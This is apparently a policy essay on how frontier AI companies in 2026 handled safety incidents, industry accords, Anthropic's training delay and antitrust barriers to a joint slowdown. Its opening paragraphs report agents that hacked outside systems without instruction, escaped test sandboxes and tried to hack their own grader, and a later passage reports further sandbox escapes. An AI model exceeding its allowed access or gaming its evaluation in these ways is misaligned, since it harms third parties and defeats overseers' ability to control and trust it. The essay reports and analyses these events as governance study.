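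That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Amodei writes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the model behind the breach had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web. Nobody was hurt, and economic damage was minimal.

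Other developers had similar, less severe incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

In late September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sutskever expects developers to become more cautious once they see a powerful AI at work. On this account, OpenAI's managers became more cautious only after a public failure, even though their own staff had warned them.

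In July employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for an international framework to slow development. Their signatures did not bind their employers, but frontier developers compete hard for a small number of skilled people, who can leave if they lose confidence in the company. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity, and ABC News reports that the industry's leaders then began calling for a slowdown.

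### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published his plan on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

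That warning is fairly specific, and in the threshold experiments only a fairly specific warning revived cooperation. But Amodei's rivals got their warning from a competitor, while the players in the experiments got theirs from the experimenter, who knew the answer.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
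2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, embedded evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to make the other frontier companies match it. He put the evaluators first because they would make it possible to check whether a later promise to slow down was being kept, though they would not slow anything down themselves.

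For the third step, he ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compared this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

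Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Musk also said AI development had to slow down. OpenAI disclosed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google. The three companies had been in contact as members of the Frontier Model Forum since 2023.

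President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised on 29 September to "never stifle" the growth of AI. He described AI as a race against China with no second place. The two countries had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he had not wanted even that, "because we're leading".

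His refusal made the second step of Amodei's plan much harder, because some of the coordination it called for needed government support. It also makes the companies' response better evidence of whether they will cooperate voluntarily, because nobody could have told what they would have done by themselves if Washington had ordered a slowdown.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Later on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The executives were Anthropic's Amodei, xAI's Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is one page long, with the signatures on a second page. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to start using it.

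Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they must stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
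2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law at some point.

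None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much computing power it may use. A company with excellent controls, a diligent auditor and an attentive board could still train its next model as quickly as its chips allow. The board committee might delay a model until engineers fixed a problem, but each company would make that decision separately.

On paper, the Seoul commitments of 2024 were stricter than the Accord because they included a promise to hold back any model that was too risky. The Accord has no comparable rule, but it goes further on oversight, especially by giving the board a role. Its clause about hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents. But Deutscher notes that the companies already had several of the practices in place.

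Enforcement is weak too. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name somebody to oversee it, with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among the experts sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

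The Accord doesn't show that the companies would never sign a limit on pace, because their host had ruled out restrictions earlier that day. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who had spent the month arguing for a slowdown, signed anyway, and both he and Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke as if the matter were settled, saying that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

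The regular meetings could be the most useful part. They include Musk's company, which did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Nvidia, whose chips most developers need. In principle, the companies could use them to agree on tests that a model must pass before its developer trains a stronger one, which would slow everyone down when models failed. The chip industry's history is a reason not to expect this, because its companies also met regularly to plan their technology together and produced a faster schedule than the old one.

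### Launches, share offerings and employees' fears

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the Accord. Altman told CNBC the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." Halting the rollout was a real sacrifice, though a temporary one. His claim about training is harder to assess, because outsiders rarely know which models a company planned to train.

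On the day of that interview, OpenAI also held its yearly developer conference. It presented many new products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. A company can hold back one model for safety reasons and still use its others to compete as hard as ever.

OpenAI postponed its initial public offering, and Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly still trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With that much private money available, a company can delay going public without scaling back its plans.

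Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. In its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The potential valuation helps to explain why the risks have not stopped anyone. In the two-developer game, danger makes rivals cooperate only if it grows faster than the prize, and investors were valuing the prize at a level with few precedents.

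The three leading developers all released stronger models within about two months of their leaders' calls for a slower pace. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market the same month. Companies plan releases months ahead, and a model that came out in October may have finished most of its training before Amodei's essay. The launches are therefore better evidence of the companies' willingness to hold back finished products than of the pace of new training.

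On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the ones the companies sold and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

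OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A developer that keeps its best model to itself loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. So withholding a release protects the public from misuse but may do little to slow the process that alarmed Amodei in September.

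### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Smaller-scale research would continue.

He announced two other measures at the same time. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. This wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Researchers normally use a new model to speed up work on its successor as soon as they have access to it, and Anthropic would give up two weeks of that help with each generation.

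These measures are the period's clearest case of a leading developer slowing itself down. According to Anthropic's own launch figures, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the freelance projects on a test called the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, against about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic therefore held back while it was at or near the front, unlike Merck, which lent its factories to Johnson & Johnson after its own vaccines had failed. The convergence prediction most needs support from cases like Anthropic's, in which the developer holding back is not already behind.

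Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. This makes the decision look more deliberate and less like panic, but it also weakens the case that a particular scare led the company to make this sacrifice. The incident that worried him most had happened months earlier at another company.

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which produce many improvements. Another is that its announcement did not bind other developers.

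In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". At 2 to 3 days each, it would take well over a hundred such delays to gain one year. The comparison is crude, since a delay observed by every developer would presumably do much more than one company's delay, but it shows how little even a leading developer can achieve alone. The students who had to buy poker chips without knowing the threshold faced the same problem, and most of them bought only the cheap ones.

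The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and a delay can be useful in other ways. Anthropic could use the six weeks to protect its models from theft or to find out why one of them misbehaves. Anthropic also showed that a highly valued company can publicly postpone its most important project, which gives OpenAI or Google an example to follow if either decides to do the same.

By 5 December, OpenAI's rivals had had only five days to respond. OpenAI itself had taken about two months to sign agreements with embedded evaluators after Altman expressed enthusiasm for them, so it would be too early to conclude much from a rival's silence.

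Amodei wanted regulation as well as these measures. In the same essay, he proposed that Congress write five things into law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Unlike the Accord, the last two would directly restrict the speed of development. He still regarded an outright halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

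### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI made a rare joint statement on 5 December. Their models had discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

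A few days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The statement did not announce a pause.

The two companies are among the fiercest competitors in the industry, but after finding something dangerous they cooperated, choosing to handle it in the same way and saying so together. They gave up little by doing this, because neither makes its money by selling ways to break codes, and either would have suffered badly if criminals had used its model to empty bank accounts. The government was also pressuring both, so it is hard to say how much they would have done otherwise.

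The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her objection applies to pacing in general, because two companies can keep a secret or delay a model only until a third makes the same discovery.

At almost the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible and "human-centred" AI development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. The leading companies had already signed several sets of general principles, which are the easiest kind of commitment to sign.

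### Agreement, matching, unilateral action and talk

The table groups the main responses by whether the companies agreed on them, copied them from one another, made them alone or only talked about them.

| Response in 2026 | Who | Kind | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a slower pace, September | Heads of the leading labs | Talk | Nothing directly |
| Embedded evaluators, September to November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Matching | Some secrecy |
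| Halted rollout, 28 September | OpenAI | Unilateral action | Sales of one model for a time |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies | Agreement | The cost of audits and some independence |
| Postponed share offering, September | OpenAI | Unilateral action | A chance to raise money from the public |
| Training delay, release pause and 14-day wait, 30 November | Anthropic | Unilateral action | Revenue and at least six weeks on its next model |
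| Dumfries House Principles, December | Several companies | Agreement | Very little |
| Cryptography statement, 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreement on a narrow subject | Free use of some findings |

Whenever a company in the table held back a model, it made that decision alone. When several companies signed an agreement, it covered controls, audits, principles or the handling of secrets, and did not limit how fast they could build. Drug makers behaved similarly in the pandemic, when they shared trials and laboratory data but kept control of their best products.

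Embedded evaluators are the best example of one developer matching another's safety measure. Anthropic promised them on 12 September and announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations, including METR. Letting outsiders see how it trains its models is risky for a developer, even if it limits what they may publish. OpenAI took that risk about two months after Anthropic's promise, though no law or contract with Anthropic required it to. Amodei's account of a "Race to the Top" had rested mostly on anecdotes about recruits, and this adds a public example with dates.

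The six signatories of the Accord also promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. This extends the practice to Google, Meta and xAI in a milder form, since an auditor who visits from time to time sees less than one who works in the building every day.

The September declarations had some value even though they were only talk. Talking helped in some of the experiments described earlier, and players in an assurance game need some way to find out what the others intend. After September, each leading developer could at least quote its rivals' own words when it asked them to slow down. The declarations would have been more useful if they had included conditions. A developer can say "AI should slow down" and still do almost anything, but a rival can accept or refuse an offer such as "we will delay our next model if you delay yours".

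### Were the leaders protecting their own position?

Critics suspect that the companies called for a slowdown because it suited them. Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking rules that would favour them, and parts of Amodei's plan fit that suspicion. He asked governments to make other frontier companies match a step that Anthropic had already decided to take. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed down equally, the leaders would keep their lead and save a great deal of money on chips, while a newcomer that hoped to catch up by moving faster would lose its best chance.

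OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering selling shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company that seems responsible, and politicians may regulate it less strictly. On this view, the Accord was a bargain in which the companies promised to continue much of what they were already doing and in return had the support of a president who opposed restrictions.

The developers made sacrifices before anyone else was required to. A company that only wanted to keep newcomers out would press for rules and keep building until it got them. Anthropic delayed its next model and stopped releasing new frontier models generally while it was preparing to persuade investors that it was worth more than $2 trillion. OpenAI halted a rollout and postponed its share offering. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

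He is not a neutral judge of his own company's sacrifices, and outsiders cannot measure most of them. The AI Futures Project's estimate does not settle the matter either. A delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days could still lose Anthropic customers, or it could do the company little harm if its chips and researchers had other useful work in the meantime.

Self-interest explains the Accord and the Dumfries House Principles well, since both brought good publicity for little sacrifice. It explains the training delay less well, because a leader that slows down alone helps the rivals it is supposedly trying to shut out. Anthropic may have accepted a small disadvantage now to win favourable laws later, but the speed limits Amodei wants Congress to pass would bind Anthropic too, and would bind it hardest if it stayed in the lead.

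Amodei set a standard for judging the delay when he wrote in September that "the stakes are too high for pacing to be an empty exercise" and insisted that developers had to use the time well. Anthropic expects to begin pretraining in January. If it can then show that it has closed security holes or learned to prevent dangerous behaviour, the charge of posturing will be much harder to sustain.

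## Would an agreement among AI developers to slow down be legal?

Anthropic did not need permission to delay its next model by six weeks. If it had agreed on the same delay with OpenAI and Google, a US court might have ruled the agreement illegal without considering the reasons for it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company that acts alone.

### From shared warnings to a joint pause

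On Felstead's account of the case law, limits on output carry the most legal risk and exchanges of safety information carry much less. Applied to the five forms of cooperation, the law looks roughly like this:

| Form | Likely treatment in court | What could cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Usually lawful | Talk that strays into prices, costs or release plans |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Testers who learn a rival's plans for unreleased models |
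| Common standards | Rule of reason | Terms that shut out newcomers or discourage anyone from doing better |
| Pooled resources | Rule of reason | Limits on what members may research separately |
| Limits on pace or release | Possibly per se illegal | The limit itself |

Companies face the least legal risk when they exchange warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Felstead thinks this exemption might cover some AI safety research, though he would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. But a safety motive does not protect every agreement. If two labs set a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford safety research, a court could treat that as ordinary price fixing.

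Registering as a research venture, as many chip consortia did, would help developers who built tests together, but registration does not cover limits on output, such as an agreement to stop training.

A joint limit on pace might still avoid the per se rule, under which courts condemn an agreement without examining its effects on competition. Felstead points to *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because teams cannot compete at all without agreeing on some restraints. Courts also hesitate to apply it to arrangements they have little experience of, such as an AI pause. But the companies could still lose once a court examined the agreement's effects, as the NCAA did.

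### Making a pause work makes it easier to prove

To assure one another that they would all slow down, developers would have to make firm commitments, tell each other when a model fails a test, check that everyone has stopped, and penalise anyone who has not. Felstead argues that these same features would establish that a possibly illegal agreement existed and what its terms were. In many conspiracy cases, the plaintiff's hardest task is to show that the rivals agreed on anything, but developers in a well-designed pause would have put their agreement in writing.

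Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme of this kind in 2023. If tests show that a new model could help make biological weapons, for example, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and holds back related research. It notifies the other frontier developers, who take the same steps. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and add safeguards, and work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds.

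Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with outside testing | High, and possibly per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but real |
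| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None for companies that obey it |

With a mutual auditor, developers sign nothing with their competitors. But each promises to stop when another developer's model fails the auditor's tests, so one company's bad result still holds back another company's products. Separate contracts have not always protected companies from antitrust liability. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own e-book contract with Apple. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over who pauses, would at least give the developers an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason.

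In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing, but it can hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent. Felstead therefore thinks that carrying out the promise could raise antitrust issues.

Even a public offer carries some legal risk. If one developer offered to delay a model on condition that a rival did the same, and the rival accepted, the two would have an agreement. The FTC has also acted against offers that nobody accepted. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest how Valassis and its main rival could end a price war. Cautious lawyers will therefore advise executives to make vague statements, which do the least to reassure rivals.

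### Why safety is a weak defence

The Supreme Court has already rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

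The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so judges applying the rule of reason could consider only how a restraint affected competition, not whether competition was a good idea. It added that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act, and that an industry that wanted an exemption should ask Congress for one.

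Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought or sold an AI product. A court might also be more lenient towards monitored pauses that begin only when a model fails a test. The engineers' ban was much cruder, since it covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones.

AI differs from engineering more clearly in the scale of the possible harm than in who would be harmed, since people who cross a badly built bridge are not usually the engineer's customers either. Victims of a collapsed bridge can sue, and the profession can learn from the accident, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions. A judge would still have to decide whether such a catastrophe was likely enough to justify the pause, and experts disagree about that.

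Having to make this argument could hurt a company even if it eventually won. Felstead says the company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, further class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can act independently of the federal government.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed the first such lawsuit on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,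 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own words, and allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They describe this sequence:

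- On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which the plaintiffs treat as an offer. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day, which they treat as acceptance.
- Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption.
- The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

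The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that the companies recognised their conduct as coordination, since they asked whether it was lawful, and showed intent by going ahead anyway. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and they hardly need to, because under the engineers' case a sincere fear is not a defence. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

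The alleged agreement is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Courts do not infer a conspiracy just because rivals watch one another and act alike, and Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* for this point. Musk replied to the essay with "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, but that opinion commits him to nothing. Altman did promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but evaluators do not slow a company down. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the defendants because it confirms private work between rivals. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand records of what the companies discussed.

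Any loss would also be difficult to prove. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models within about two months of the alleged agreement, so subscribers would have to prove that they would have had even better models without it.

No ruling in the case was publicly known as of early December. Even if the plaintiffs lose, executives now know that a friendly public reply to a competitor can be used as evidence against them.

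### Asking Washington for permission

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune reports that he wanted the government to mediate between the developers "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His own plan required more than this, because such a waiver might let developers discuss a limit on pace without letting them agree on one. The Justice Department also cannot suspend the Sherman Act by itself. A waiver from the department, like its COVID-19 letters, would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

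Altman's refusal to wait and David Sacks's dare to the companies to slow down immediately both make sense for a company acting alone, but neither helps a developer that will stop only if its rivals promise to stop too, because the legal risk comes from that promise.

Congress could grant a real exemption, and a bill to do so already existed. On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented it mainly as a way to stop foreign competitors from copying American models. But the bill would also let developers agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. They could do this only to reduce certain risks, which include:

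- help with making biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates any of these dangers.

Before starting a joint delay, the developers would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. They would not need approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose.

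The bill is generous in some respects. It sets no time limit on a pause and requires the department to keep the notices secret, whereas Felstead had recommended in March that any exemption for output limits be transparent, temporary and open to review. The bill states that price fixing and market division remain illegal, but applies that statement only to information sharing, not to joint delays. Developers who used a pause to fix prices would presumably fail the test of purpose anyway.

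In other respects the developers could find the exemption hard to rely on. A pause could save them billions of dollars on chips, and they would have to persuade a court that these savings were no real part of its purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause, and would have to show that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. The bill counts AI development by China that poses a threat among those risks, so an administration opposed to slowing down could argue that a pause would help China.

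The sponsors had already made the exemption harder for officials to cancel. An earlier House version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required developers to notify the FTC as well, and would have ended their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill instead requires the Attorney General to make that case in court.

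Google was the only frontier developer on the list of supporters that Schiff's office published, and in its statement it praised shared threat intelligence and standards but did not mention delays. wtfvote.us (2026) lists the bill as before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The House version, *H.R. 9914* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the subscribers noted in their complaint that no exemption was in force when they sued.

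A more modest option is for the Justice Department and the FTC to issue new guidelines explaining when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Until December 2024 the agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into possible replacements, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI labs. But guidelines do not bind courts, so a developer could follow them and still lose a private suit.

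### When carmakers cooperated on clean engines

The case against an exemption rests partly on history. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In two cases, technical cooperation among carmakers turned into collusion.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been sharing patents on pollution controls and presented this as a joint effort against smog. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold the technology back, partly by agreeing that none of them would install new devices before the others. Such an agreement would have given each company little reason to hurry. The defendants settled later that year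 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

In 2021 the European Commission decided a similar case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. The three carmakers had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and reached an understanding that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The decision was the Commission's first in a cartel case to rest entirely on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

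The German carmakers' case is a better comparison for common safety standards than for a pause, because the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while a pause would hold back one that might endanger it. AI developers could agree on tests and safeguards and then quietly agree that nobody would go beyond them, as the carmakers did. A careful company would lose its reason to improve, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" would stop. Any exemption should therefore let developers agree on minimum standards without letting them agree not to exceed them.

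### What would the critics do instead?

Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey, published in November, opposed an exemption, and only one of the seven quoted was open to one. Most would, however, welcome guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, and one added that the agencies should reply promptly. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. One critic objected even to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and because advocates of other social goals might then ask for the same treatment. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how it chose its experts, so the survey is a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view is.

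*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, *Washington Monthly*, 2026) more bluntly calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". It instead proposes a structure for safety talks that would operate until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

Others want the government to make the decisions itself. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance because major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Regulation would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

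A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Senate leaders that month to have the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. Its letter (ARI, 2026) also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones, while the Senate draft would override state AI laws. At least four signatories, including Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, had also endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill. These groups evidently see an exemption as a supplement to regulation, not a substitute.

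An American exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. EU law permits some agreements that restrict competition if they promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to approve an agreement in advance, but they no longer can. Constantin notes that the Commission has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. The comfort letters the Commission issued during the pandemic suggest that it could still reassure AI developers if it wanted to.

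### Obstacle or excuse?

Developers have done a good deal without an antitrust waiver. They have tested one another's models, exchanged jailbreaks, copied Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators and signed the White House Accord. In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. Anthropic later delayed its next model. Antitrust law made some of the joint work, including the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, slower and more cautious, but did not stop it.

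No responsible lawyer, however, could tell a frontier developer that signing a binding joint pause was safe, and *Buist* makes the legal risk harder to dismiss. If the developers are in an assurance game, this matters a great deal, because the law discourages the promises that would let them trust one another.

Even so, the law is probably not the main obstacle. The government could try to protect a joint pause under the Defense Production Act, as it protected suppliers of pandemic equipment. The Trump administration has not done so because the president does not want a slowdown, and he would probably oppose one even if the Sherman Act did not exist.

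The developers also still have legal options. They could send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter. The request wouldn't commit them to anything, and it would show the public what they were prepared to give up. They could also support a law that slows all of them, as Amodei has. A company that blames antitrust law for its speed but does neither is using the law as an excuse. If Congress passes the exemption, the Justice Department will soon see how many developers want to use it.

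## Could developers verify an agreement, and would outsiders undo it?

Suppose Congress passed the exemption and the leading developers signed an agreement to limit their pace. Each would want proof that the others were complying, and all would worry about developers that had not signed.

### What an inspector would need to see

A developer can speed up by training larger models, by having AI do more of its research, or by using a new model internally long before releasing it to customers. A credible limit would have to cover all three, which leave very different kinds of evidence.

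| What the agreement limits | Evidence outside the company | Evidence inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Data centres, chip orders, electricity use | What the chips are doing and when a run began |
| AI doing AI research | Almost none | Computing power spent on experiments, and the share of the work that AI does |
| Internal use of new models | None until a release, a leak or an accident | Records of who used which model, and for what |

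Large training runs are easiest to find because they need so many chips. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and its electricity supplier knows how much power it draws. But neither the photographs nor the power records show whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' requests.

Anthropic's promises of 30 November vary in the same way. Anyone can check whether it has released a new frontier model, and its staff know whether pretraining has started. But only the company's own records would show whether it had kept its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research.

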